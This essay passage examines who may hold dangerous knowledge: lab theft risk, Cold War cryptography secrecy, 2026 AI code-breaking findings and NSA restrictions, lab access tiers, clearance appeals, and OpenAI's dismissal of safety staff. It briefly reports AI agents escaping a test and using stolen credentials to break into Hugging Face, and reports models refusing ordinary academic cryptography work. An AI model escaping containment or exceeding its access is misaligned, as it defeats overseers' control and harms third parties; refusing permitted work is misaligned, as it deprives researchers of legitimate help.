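If everyone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing in a given year, dismissing the foreigners lowers the chance of a theft from 18 to about 12 per cent. This saves the lab about a third of a month on average, much less than the 1.2 months it loses by dismissing them. But if foreigners are ten times as likely to steal, dismissing them lowers the chance of a theft from 55 to 12 per cent and saves about 2.6 months, so exclusion looks worthwhile.

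All these numbers are invented, and the answer depends on how often foreigners steal, which is the hardest number to find out. People who disagree about excluding foreigners may have different guesses about that number, and there are too few known cases to correct either guess.

The lab could also reduce the risk of theft without dismissing anyone, by letting only 50 of its 2,000 people reach the files worth stealing. Even if a third of those 50 are foreigners, and foreigners are ten times as likely to steal, the chance of a theft falls to about 2 per cent a year. That is far lower than if the lab had dismissed every foreigner and left the files open to everyone else. Restricting access works well for model weights, which few people need to handle, but less well for training methods, which hundreds of engineers may need to know.

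## Can dangerous knowledge be kept to approved people? The case of cryptography

Limiting access to 50 people can protect a lab's model weights, because nobody else can work out the numbers by thinking, but it can't stop an outsider from making a mathematical discovery independently. Cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes, relies on such discoveries, so it is the hardest test of whether institutions can restrict dangerous knowledge to approved people.

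Much of the internet's security relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. In *public-key cryptography*, each user publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. An attacker who could solve the underlying problem could work out the secret key from the public one. Cryptographers trust a code mainly because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. If a rule limits who may try, cryptographers have less reason to trust the codes that survive.

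### How long secret discoveries stayed secret

Public-key cryptography was discovered in secret before it was discovered publicly. James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, had the basic idea by 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept both secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT announced essentially Cocks's method in 1977. None of them knew of the British work, which GCHQ acknowledged only in 1997.

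A method for attacking codes stayed secret longer. By 1974 IBM researchers had discovered *differential cryptanalysis*, which compares how small changes in a message alter its coded form. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked them not to publish it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, discovered the method independently and published it in 1990.

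These secrets lasted four, six and 16 years, at a time when few people outside governments studied codes. A secret is much harder to keep when more people are looking for it. Suppose each outside group has a 5 per cent chance of finding a particular result in any month. The result then has a 54 per cent chance of staying secret for a year if one group is looking, but only about a 5 per cent chance if five groups are looking independently. Capable AI models probably increase both the number of groups that can look and each group's chance of success.

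### Davida, Inman and the review of papers

The NSA first tried to restrain academic cryptographers soon after Diffie and Hellman's paper. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. In April 1978 the government sent him a secrecy order under a 1951 law that continued wartime patent secrecy into peacetime. Davida could have gone to prison for discussing his invention. His university's chancellor protested, and the government lifted the order in June.

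The order barred one inventor from discussing one device for less than two months, and it did not stop anyone else from inventing something similar. Bobby Inman, the admiral who ran the NSA, later treated the order as a bureaucratic mistake. But in interviews and a speech in early 1979, he warned that open discussion of cryptography could help foreign governments adopt codes the agency could not read, and could expose weaknesses in America's own codes. He wanted legal powers like those the government has over nuclear weapons research, but Congress did not grant them.

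Inman then tried persuasion. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose members included Davida and the agency's top lawyer. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and a committee could advise on disputes. Like the physicists' committee of 1940, the arrangement had no legal force, and authors would remain free to publish.

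Davida dissented, arguing that the agency had not shown the harm it feared and that businesses and citizens needed strong codes to protect the growing amount of data on computers. He also expected restraint to damage research well beyond cryptography, because the same mathematics is used throughout computer science.

Some authors did send in papers during the 1980s, but the practice faded as the field grew. In 1989 the NSA objected to the publication of a paper on fast encryption software by Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at Xerox. Someone who had a copy passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. As with Joliot in 1939, it took only one person to defeat an attempt to keep research from being published.

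### The export controls of the 1990s

The government had much stronger powers over exports. It classed encryption software as a munition, and in the early 1990s companies could easily get export permission only for weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used idle computers to try keys and broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser in about eight days.

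Americans could still study strong codes and use them at home, which made the controls hard to enforce because software crosses borders easily. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and brought no charges. The rules did not restrict printed matter, so his supporters printed the program's source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

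In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt communications strongly while government agencies held spare keys. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) recounts how the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the design. The government eventually dropped the chip. Blaze worked for AT&T, not the NSA, so the flaw might have remained if only the agency's own people had been allowed to test such systems.

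In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges found that the export rules on source code violated the right to free speech, and in January 2000 the government relaxed most of the controls. The controls had kept strong encryption out of many ordinary exported products for most of a decade, although people usually describe them as a failure. They did not stop anyone determined to get it. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the weak keys created to comply with the export rules, which attackers could use to read supposedly secure traffic.

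In those disputes, the agency mainly wanted to stop others from getting strong codes. The knowledge at issue in 2026 is how to break codes that billions of people already use. This gives the government a better argument for secrecy, because publishing a weakness can hurt users before they can replace the code.

### From private talks to a public warning

The current dispute began in private in the summer of 2026. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

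The administration asked the labs to pause. Anonymous sources in a Reuters report, which The Jerusalem Post carried as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, said that Anthropic had held back such research since October, that Google's had nearly stopped in November, and that OpenAI had paused too. VandeHei was less sure that all the labs had complied.

On 2 December the NSA urged organisations that run national security systems to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, codes designed to resist future quantum computers. In their joint statement three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses lay in the mathematics and had always existed. The weaknesses do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. The companies had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but now aim to finish in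 the first half of 2027.

The two labs found weaknesses separately, which suggests that other groups with similar models could do the same. This evidence is limited because the statement does not make clear whether they found the same weakness, and because engineers at the two companies read the same papers, train similar models and sometimes move between them.

Officials have not named the vulnerable codes, but they could hardly recommend replacements without giving a hint. *The Internet Needs New Locks. Don't Let NSA Pick Them* (Soghoian, 2026) explains how cryptographers interpreted the hint. Many websites and messaging services use *elliptic curves*, a type of public-key cryptography, with 256-bit keys. The NSA's list of approved codes includes elliptic curves only at 384 bits or more. Cryptographers concluded that the 256-bit versions were broken or much weaker than they had believed.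 Google then announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser will stop trusting the certificates of websites that use the most common 256-bit curve.

Alfred Menezes, a veteran of the field, speculates that the signs fit an attack that makes these curves trillions of times easier to break. The best published general attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps. A trillion is about 2^40, so an attack a trillion times faster would take about 2^88 steps, which is far too many for a criminal gang but perhaps not for a state with specialised chips. With the same speed-up, a 384-bit curve would still take about 2^152 steps. This is guesswork about an unpublished result, but it would explain both the urgent advice and the assurance that the public faces no immediate threat.

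In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission. An outsider in December 2026 has more to go on, including the type of code and the key length. The outsider also knows that a search with AI succeeded, and people work harder on a problem once they know it has a solution.

### Reported plans and adopted rules

On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much broader restrictions and had shared its proposals with AI companies. Under these proposals, people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see significant code-breaking findings first, and AI models available to the public would give less help in finding weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. Governments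 often demand clearances from contractors who do secret work for them, but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

Two days later the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The agency described its work with the companies as protection against foreign spies. According to DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026), it did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow their research. Reuters' sources call the NSA's approach to the companies a request, while Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) calls it a directive and says its legal authority is unclear.

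Since 8 December, Anthropic's own rules have barred customers from using its Claude models to develop new or better ways to break widely used cryptography, including outdated codes that some systems still run. *Anthropic's new Claude safeguards explained* (Okeke, 2026) reports the company's estimate that this will affect fewer than six in 100,000 sessions on one of the models, Opus. But very few people use Claude for cryptography, so the rule could disrupt a large share of the field.

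| Measure | Status on 9 December 2026 | People it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the findings and methods | Adopted by Anthropic and OpenAI | Everyone without approved access |
| Pause in AI-driven cryptography research | Reported; the NSA has not confirmed asking for it | Researchers at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
| Ban on using Claude to develop new code-breaking methods | Company rule, in force since 8 December | All of Anthropic's customers |
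| Clearances for sensitive cryptography work | Proposal, reported by Reuters | People in the AI industry |
| First look at significant findings for the NSA | Proposal, reported by Reuters | Labs that make such findings |
| Reserving code-breaking abilities for government bodies and national laboratories | Suggested by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith | Private companies and the public |

Anthropic's rule applies even to members of its Cyber Verification Program, who are security professionals the company has already vetted. A professor with decades of published work gets the same refusal as an anonymous user. This saves the company from judging people's intentions, but it also blocks those best able to find and report weaknesses.

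### Sam Altman's case for government control

In a podcast released on 6 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said encryption was a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it. He thought the government was right to decide how people conduct such work and "who sees what when".

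The argument for this is good. A lab that finds a weakness does not know which military systems depend on the code or whether a foreign agency has already found the same weakness, but the NSA may. A short finding is also easy to steal, and both labs' security falls well short of what would stop a hostile state. If two rival companies each chose when to publish, the one in the greater hurry would decide for both.

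This argument is strongest when applied to one finding at a time. Requiring clearances would go further, because it would restrict who may do the research at all. Officials could check the people most exposed to foreign recruiters, and fewer people would know each result. But only citizens can get a full clearance, and the labs' research teams are international. Experts told Reuters that foreign staff would probably have to stop work on research they had written themselves (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). A mathematician who lost access this way would still remember the mathematics and could take a job in London or Beijing.

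The self-taught programmer could apply, but she could not do sensitive cryptography at a lab until she had clearance. Nothing in the reported plan would stop her from doing it at home with her own tools.

### Goldwasser and the other critics

Shafi Goldwasser shared the 2012 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. In Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she welcomes closer coordination between labs, security agencies and academic cryptographers, and accepts careful disclosure when engineers need time to fix a system. But she objects to slowing discovery itself, because decades of open attempts to break modern codes have made them strong, and because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few labs.

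She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography. She published her essay two days before Reuters reported the clearance proposal, so she was not replying to it. Anthropic and OpenAI approvingly cited her point about adversaries in their joint statement, although both had reportedly paused the kind of research she wants to continue.

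In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026), who teaches cryptography at the University of Michigan, considers the safety concerns legitimate but thinks broad restrictions would be a catastrophe for public research. Some of his colleagues report that models now refuse ordinary academic work they would have helped with weeks earlier. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards may block harmless work in areas such as number theory and the design of new codes.

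Grubbs also thinks the restrictions could delay the repairs. Engineers have to find the vulnerable systems, compare replacements and check that the new designs are sound, and AI models could help with all of this. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions while start-ups and independent researchers go without. He predicts that over several years some American cryptographers would move to Europe, others would join frontier labs and work in secret, and fewer of the best foreign students would come to the United States. He made these predictions within days of the first restrictions, but they resemble what happened to the recruitment of Chinese students in the late 2010s.

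Opposition to research controls comes from industry as well as academia. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that prominent industry figures also think the controls would hurt national security. Castro, of the think tank ITIF, argues that they would leave consumers, companies and the government more exposed, because fewer people would be looking for weaknesses to fix. He wants to keep research open and handle dangerous results through responsible disclosure.

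Soghoian, an independent security researcher, argues that restrictions would help China. Cryptographers now routinely use AI in their research and would not give it up. If American models refused to help, he expects many to switch to Chinese ones. AI companies often train new models on what users type, so the world's best cryptographers could end up teaching Chinese models to break codes. Researchers could avoid this by running a downloaded Chinese model on their own computers or through an American cloud company, but Soghoian thinks many would use the Chinese companies' own services because they are more convenient.

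He also distrusts the NSA's advice because the agency has misled people before. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 exposed its efforts to weaken encryption, including its influence on an official standard for generating keys. The government later withdrew the affected method. This history gives cryptographers reason to worry about showing the agency new weaknesses first. The agency could use a weakness to read foreign messages, and it would then have an interest in delaying the repair.

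### One finding or a whole subject

Altman's and Goldwasser's arguments both allow for withholding a finding temporarily. Security researchers have long done this with ordinary software flaws. They tell the maintainers privately, agree on a deadline (often 90 days), and publish once a fix is out or the deadline passes. The restriction covers only that flaw and ends by a known date.

A limit on who may study code-breaking has no such end, because fixing one code does not rule out a weakness in another. Officials could always give the same reason for keeping the limit. It also applies to people who would find flaws and report them. The security analyst Rich Mogull, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Restrictions on AI Cryptography Work* (2026), says, "Banning the research would only stop the people who report what they find."

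A ban on American services would inconvenience some criminals, and a delay of a few months is useful if engineers spend it replacing weak codes. But an American clearance rule would hardly affect a foreign intelligence agency with its own models and mathematicians, the adversary officials worry about most.

The labs' methods fall somewhere between the two kinds of restriction. A weakness in one elliptic curve becomes much less dangerous once people stop using that curve. A general technique for getting a model to find weaknesses would remain dangerous because someone could use it on the next code, but it would be just as useful to defenders. Withholding it indefinitely would come close to restricting the whole subject, even if no rule barred anyone from studying that subject.

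### Months for secrecy, years for repair

How long either restriction could work depends largely on *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download. A lab cannot refuse a request made to a copy on someone else's computer. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Mogull's looser estimate is that restricted abilities usually appear in cheap or free models within a year.

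The gap in code-breaking could be longer than these estimates, which start from released models, because Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries with models they had not released. A model with a good benchmark score also may not be able to do original mathematics, and users would still have to pay for the computing power. But they would know roughly where to look, which could shorten the gap.

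On a rough timetable, the race could be close. Suppose the labs had their code-breaking models by October 2026, and the public would normally have got equally capable ones three months later. Open-weight models that trail public releases by three to seven months would then match them between April and August 2027. Chrome's change in March would come just before then. The two labs plan to finish moving their own systems by the end of June, during that dangerous period, although their critical systems will move earlier.

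Many other systems will take much longer. A federal plan completed in October would discourage codes vulnerable to quantum computers after 2030 and forbid them in federal systems only after 2035. Nobody can count on keeping the weakness secret until then, so the old schedule is now too slow for any system that depends on an affected code.

Replacing a code also does not protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. This is a reason to keep a code-breaking method secret even after the code has been replaced, though a weak one if others are likely to find the method anyway. A diplomat whose messages from 2026 must stay private until 2040 should assume that the method will not stay secret that long.

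Clearances would be too slow for this timetable. If a Top Secret case still takes about eight months, a researcher who applied in December 2026 could expect an answer around August 2027. On the estimates above, open-weight models would have caught up by then.

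## Who should hold the power to exclude, and who checks them?

Limiting knowledge to approved people requires someone to approve them, and in 2011 the US government found that it had no one to do this. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, until it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of the known human patients. Fouchier's team had sent its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. Before either journal published the work, officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity what to do.

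The board unanimously advised the journals to publish the main conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government would give those details to scientists with a legitimate need for them, such as those monitoring wild viruses for dangerous mutations.

No system existed for deciding who those scientists were. The editor of *Science* said he would cut the paper only if the government had a written plan for getting the details to responsible researchers who asked. Fouchier had started from an Indonesian strain, so a list without Indonesians would have excluded people who urgently needed the information. Freedom-of-information law might also have let anyone demand the details from the government. Export controls exempt research that scientists are free to publish, but the research may lose that exemption once somebody restricts it.

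In February 2012 the World Health Organization gathered 22 people in Geneva, many of them flu specialists. They preferred full publication after a delay, partly because they saw no quick way to set up restricted access. The American board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers and voted 18 to 0 to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

The majority had several reasons. Fouchier had made it clearer that the ferrets which caught his virus through the air did not die of it. The board had also heard more about how the mutations could help with surveillance, and it no longer thought the papers would immediately enable misuse. There was also no workable way to share the details privately, so the choice was now between printing everything and hiding it from nearly everyone. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June. The American board could only advise,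 but the Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad, and could have stopped him by refusing one.

People on both sides complained about closed deliberation. The board had reached its first verdict in private calls and emails, and flu researchers objected that they had been given little chance to respond. After the second meeting, which was also partly closed, board member Michael Osterholm complained to the National Institutes of Health that officials had arranged the agenda and speakers to favour publication. His complaint should be treated with some caution because he had been on the losing side, but outsiders could not check it because they had not heard the closed sessions.

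The next arrangement was more secretive. In 2017 the US health department set up a committee to review funding for experiments that could make dangerous viruses spread more easily. The department did not publish the members' names or their reviews. In 2019 journalists learned that the committee had approved new work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka. Officials said the reviews contained confidential details from grant applications. That would justify removing some passages, but it hardly explains withholding the reviewers' names.

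### Applying to a lab for access

AI labs have built a working procedure for approving people, which the government lacked in 2012. OpenAI's scheme began as Trusted Access for Cyber, which it described as an "identity and trust-based framework", and is now part of a set of security products called Daybreak. Approved users get models that refuse fewer requests about computer security. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, is meant for work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds specialised models and covers authorised attacks on a customer's own systems.

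The self-taught programmer could apply for Blue. According to OpenAI, she would need a paid plan, stricter account security, a physical security key and proof of identity. OpenAI then weighs her intended use, the risks, and whether she could strengthen security more widely. It does not list a degree as a requirement. It does not explain what "risk considerations" include, so she could not tell whether her calls to China would matter.

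She could not apply for Red, which is open only to organisations, apart from a few individuals with exceptional access. A company's administrator applies, describes the firm's security work, and then chooses which staff get access. A junior analyst at an approved bank can therefore use tools that an independent researcher with twenty years' experience cannot. OpenAI has reasons to prefer companies, which can supervise their staff and have more to lose if the staff misuse the models. But this makes having an employer a qualification, and many of the people who find flaws in open-source software work alone.

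An applicant refused by OpenAI has little recourse. The company may offer her another attempt at verification, but its support staff cannot overrule the result or give details of the checks. OpenAI once removed access from some Blue users because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

Anthropic gives outsiders access by two routes. Security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program. For Project Glasswing, which gives defenders its strongest security models, Anthropic chose the first partners itself in April 2026, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The process resembles a closed committee, except that Anthropic made the main partners' names public. Choosing large maintainers first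 was sensible, because one fix from Apple or Google protects hundreds of millions of people. But a small hospital software firm may have fewer resources to find its own flaws and less chance of being noticed.

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, uses a legal distinction that fits these schemes. If one person has a *right* to some knowledge, another has a duty to provide it, whereas a *privilege* only leaves someone free to act. An approved Daybreak user has permission to use certain models, but a qualified applicant has no right to approval, so OpenAI may refuse.

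That is normal for a private company choosing its customers. A refused customer can often try a competitor, though this helps less when all the leading labs use similar checks or when the government decides whom they may serve. If OpenAI explained every refusal in detail, impostors would learn how to pass, but it could still give a short explanation. It already tells users who lose access over their account security which requirement they no longer meet, and it could do the same for a failed identity check without revealing how the check works.

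### A classified threshold and a published one

Under the executive order of 2 June 2026, the American government is involved earlier, before a model is released. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, describes the procedure. Agencies had 60 days to create a classified way of measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and then release it to trusted partners chosen with officials.

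The order explicitly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A lab can legally refuse to take part, but Levi and colleagues warn that it may be less likely to win government contracts or be chosen as a trusted partner if it does. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, ten days after the order, gave labs another reason to cooperate.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials stronger formal powers under published rules. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model if that information is not enough to judge whether the developer is following the law, or to investigate serious risks across the Union, especially after a warning from an independent scientific panel. The Commission may appoint outside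 experts and require access to the model, including its source code. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and a request for access to the model must also give reasons. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

The Act also publishes a threshold of 10^25 computing operations, above which a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" and its developer has extra duties. The developer can present evidence that its model is an exception. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months. Training computation is a crude measure of danger, since better methods keep producing more capable models from the same amount. But developers can calculate before training whether they will cross the threshold, which American labs cannot do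 with a classified one.

These European powers determine only who may inspect a model, not who may work on or use one, and they don't specify how much access an inspector needs. RUSI points out that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for independent evaluators without defining the term, and that labs hesitate to open their models to the AI Office because it is also their regulator.

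RUSI's main criticism, published in June, is that officials increasingly treat access to AI as a national security matter, which a few people decide on terms nobody else can see. It objects to a government getting the first look under a secret threshold, though not to tiers as such or to governments examining models. It expects this arrangement to have three bad results.

One problem is fragmentation. Each lab and government sets its own access tiers, and some security researchers do not understand what kind of access they have. Another is exclusion, especially of people outside the United States. RUSI expects governments that fear losing access overnight to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and Singapore's national AI programme already builds on it. American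 restrictions give cautious governments another reason to choose open-weight models, but may not have caused the shift, since free models that people can adapt would be popular anyway.

RUSI takes the third result, *capture*, most seriously. It means that labs without a shared standard for access must each negotiate alone with the government, which can then shape what they sell and to whom. A company that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply-chain risk, as it did Anthropic, can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request. Labs also have an incentive to comply, because trusted-partner status could help them win government contracts. RUSI thinks a common standard would help labs resist this pressure. It might, but the largest labs would probably have the most say in writing the standard and could make the entry requirements too expensive for smaller rivals.

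There is a good case for keeping the threshold secret from adversaries. A published test of hacking ability would show foreign agencies which skills American officials fear most and which they can measure. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could also train its model to score just below the line. In August the White House said it did not plan to publish the details of its framework. A columnist for Semafor accepted that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, but thought the framework's real use was to give the government a head start on new abilities. A government would want to keep such information private anyway, since it might help with attacks as well as defence.

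The columnist also doubted that the government had much to hide, because nobody yet has a reliable way to certify a model as safe. If so, publishing the procedure would give away little, and other researchers could help to improve it. The government could still keep the test questions and the exact passing score secret, just as an examination board publishes a syllabus but not next year's paper. It could publish the kinds of ability it tests, who makes the decision, how many models it has examined and how often it has asked for a delay, and a foreign spy would learn very little from these facts.

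### What Egan left to the courts

In the United States, a person refused a security clearance can appeal within the government but usually cannot get a court to decide whether the refusal was right. This limit goes back to *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a Navy base that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal convictions, his failure to disclose some of them, and past drinking problems. His job required a clearance, so he lost the job.

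Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that reviews the dismissal of federal employees. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that the board could not judge the Navy's reasons for refusing the clearance. The board could check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy followed the proper steps, and whether Egan could have moved to another post. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about how someone will behave, and that outsiders lack the expertise to judge that prediction. He wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance and that officials in doubt should refuse it.

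The record of known spies suggests that officials predict such behaviour badly, which makes this reasoning awkward. A court would not necessarily predict it better. Reviewers are more useful for finding other mistakes, such as mistaken identity, a rule applied to one person and not another, or a reason unrelated to security. The Court also left Congress free to legislate for a fuller review.

The government gives people it refuses a better appeal than any lab does. An executive order from 1995 entitles a federal employee who is refused clearance to a written explanation, as detailed as national security permits, and to the documents behind it, with similar limits. The employee may hire a lawyer, reply, appear in person, and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of whom must come from outside the security field. An agency head can withhold any part of this procedure that would reveal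 too much.

Employees of private contractors get a fuller hearing because of a case brought by William Greene, an engineer who lost his clearance and his job in 1953 on the word of informants he never met. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorised the Defense Department to take away someone's work in this way, and President Eisenhower responded with new rules the following year. A contractor's employee can now argue their case before an administrative judge and usually question opposing witnesses. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals publishes the decisions without the applicants' names, so others can learn how officials apply the guidelines.

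These appeals begin only when an agency formally refuses a clearance, so they would not help an engineer whose lab acted on an official's confidential advice.

### Dissent and the dismissals at OpenAI

People who control access can use it to punish critics and cite a security rule as a respectable reason. Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance after opposing the hydrogen bomb programme, on facts that officials had mostly known for years. President Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents government whistleblowers. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked the revocation, finding that it was probably retaliation for Zaid's legal work. *Egan* therefore does not prevent every challenge. But Zaid had unusually good evidence, because the president had publicly named him among people who should lose access, and most officials with a grudge would be less open about it.

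A private employer has even more freedom. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. In July the company had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face. It let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine records of the break-in. Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

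The three published a joint letter on 8 October. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak said he was told, only verbally, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied it. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the letter describes how he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

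By contrast, OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her that access for recruiting work, and that the IT department didn't remove it when she told them she no longer needed it and asked them to. She had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies endorsed pacing in a public letter in July.

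OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said that each of the three had broken information rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader told staff in a memo that the company did not fire people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

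The public evidence is not enough to show who is right. OpenAI has not described the violations, perhaps to protect the former employees' privacy or its own legal position, and the three have a strong incentive to present their conduct favourably. Both accounts could also be partly true. If the three broke rules that many other people break, the company may have had a genuine reason to dismiss them and still have singled them out for what they said.

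The best test would be to compare their treatment with that of employees who made similar mistakes but had no connection to a safety dispute. Only OpenAI has the records needed to do this. Wang's explanation shows why the comparison matters. Large companies commonly leave old permissions in place, so an employer that searches the accounts of people it dislikes will often find something to hold against them.

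Whatever the reasons for them, the dismissals may discourage others from speaking. The three wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak, though their letter is not neutral evidence. Employees who do not know why the three were dismissed cannot easily tell what is still safe to do. The most cautious response is to stop talking to outside evaluators, who depend on such conversations to find problems. Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed that employees should be able to criticise a lab's safety reasoning in public without company clearance. That promise would give little protection if the employer could dismiss the critic for an unstated breach of some other rule.

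Since January 2026, California law has barred frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law does not clearly cover what employees tell an independent evaluator such as METR, even one their employer has invited in. A simple remedy would be a written list, agreed at the start of each evaluation, of what staff may share and with whom. That would protect the company from leaks and let an employee like Korbak show that a disclosure was allowed.

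### Safeguards and where they have been tried

The usual proposals for limiting a gatekeeper's power are published criteria, written reasons, an appeal, outside members and an expiry date. Governments have tried each of these somewhere, but seldom together and almost never for access to advanced AI.

Clearance officials and the EU both use published criteria. This lets applicants prepare and critics object, but it leaves plenty of room for judgement. Written reasons make that judgement easier to examine. They also make officials somewhat more careful before they decide, because an official who must write down that a woman calls her mother in China every week has to explain why it matters. A spy would read the reasons too, so the clearance system leaves out anything that would endanger a source, which is a better compromise than giving no reasons to anyone.

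An appeal is useful only if the person who hears it can change the result. An administrative judge can find that a contractor's employee should have a clearance, but OpenAI's support staff cannot reverse a failed verification. A lab could give this power to a few senior people outside the team that made the original decision. They might resolve most cases in a day or two, because many mistakes would involve names, documents and account settings.

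Outside members are harder to choose well. The bird flu board consisted of experts from outside the government, and they reversed their advice when the facts and the practical options changed. But nearly everyone who understood the experiments had a professional interest in influenza research or biosecurity. AI has the same problem, because the people best able to judge an unreleased model have often worked for a lab, invested in one or received money from one. The two outsiders on a federal clearance panel suggest a partial answer, because they need to know enough to recognise a bad argument but do not have to be specialists in the secret.

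Expiry dates have a poor record of ending restrictions that the gatekeeper can renew. In peacetime an American patent secrecy order lasts a year, but agencies can renew it, and the Federation of American Scientists has counted about 6,000 in force. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in their experiments that lasted a year. In both cases, the people who could extend the restriction did not have to persuade anyone outside their own group.

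OpenAI did better with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model for disinformation, so it released a small version first and larger ones in stages, to give others time to study the effects. Competition from outsiders soon made the delay hard to prolong. Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate and later the head of Conjecture, tried to reproduce the model and decided not to release his version, but two students at Brown University released theirs in August. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

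A government that controls every copy faces no such competition, so its restrictions need a stronger expiry rule. Access could open automatically on a set date unless a panel that includes outsiders votes to extend the restriction and records its reasons. The reasons could stay secret at first, with a set date for releasing them. A 2026 threshold for dangerous hacking ability will probably be of little use to a spy in 2029, so the National Security Agency could by then publish which models it delayed, for how long and why. Nobody has yet tried this with an AI model.
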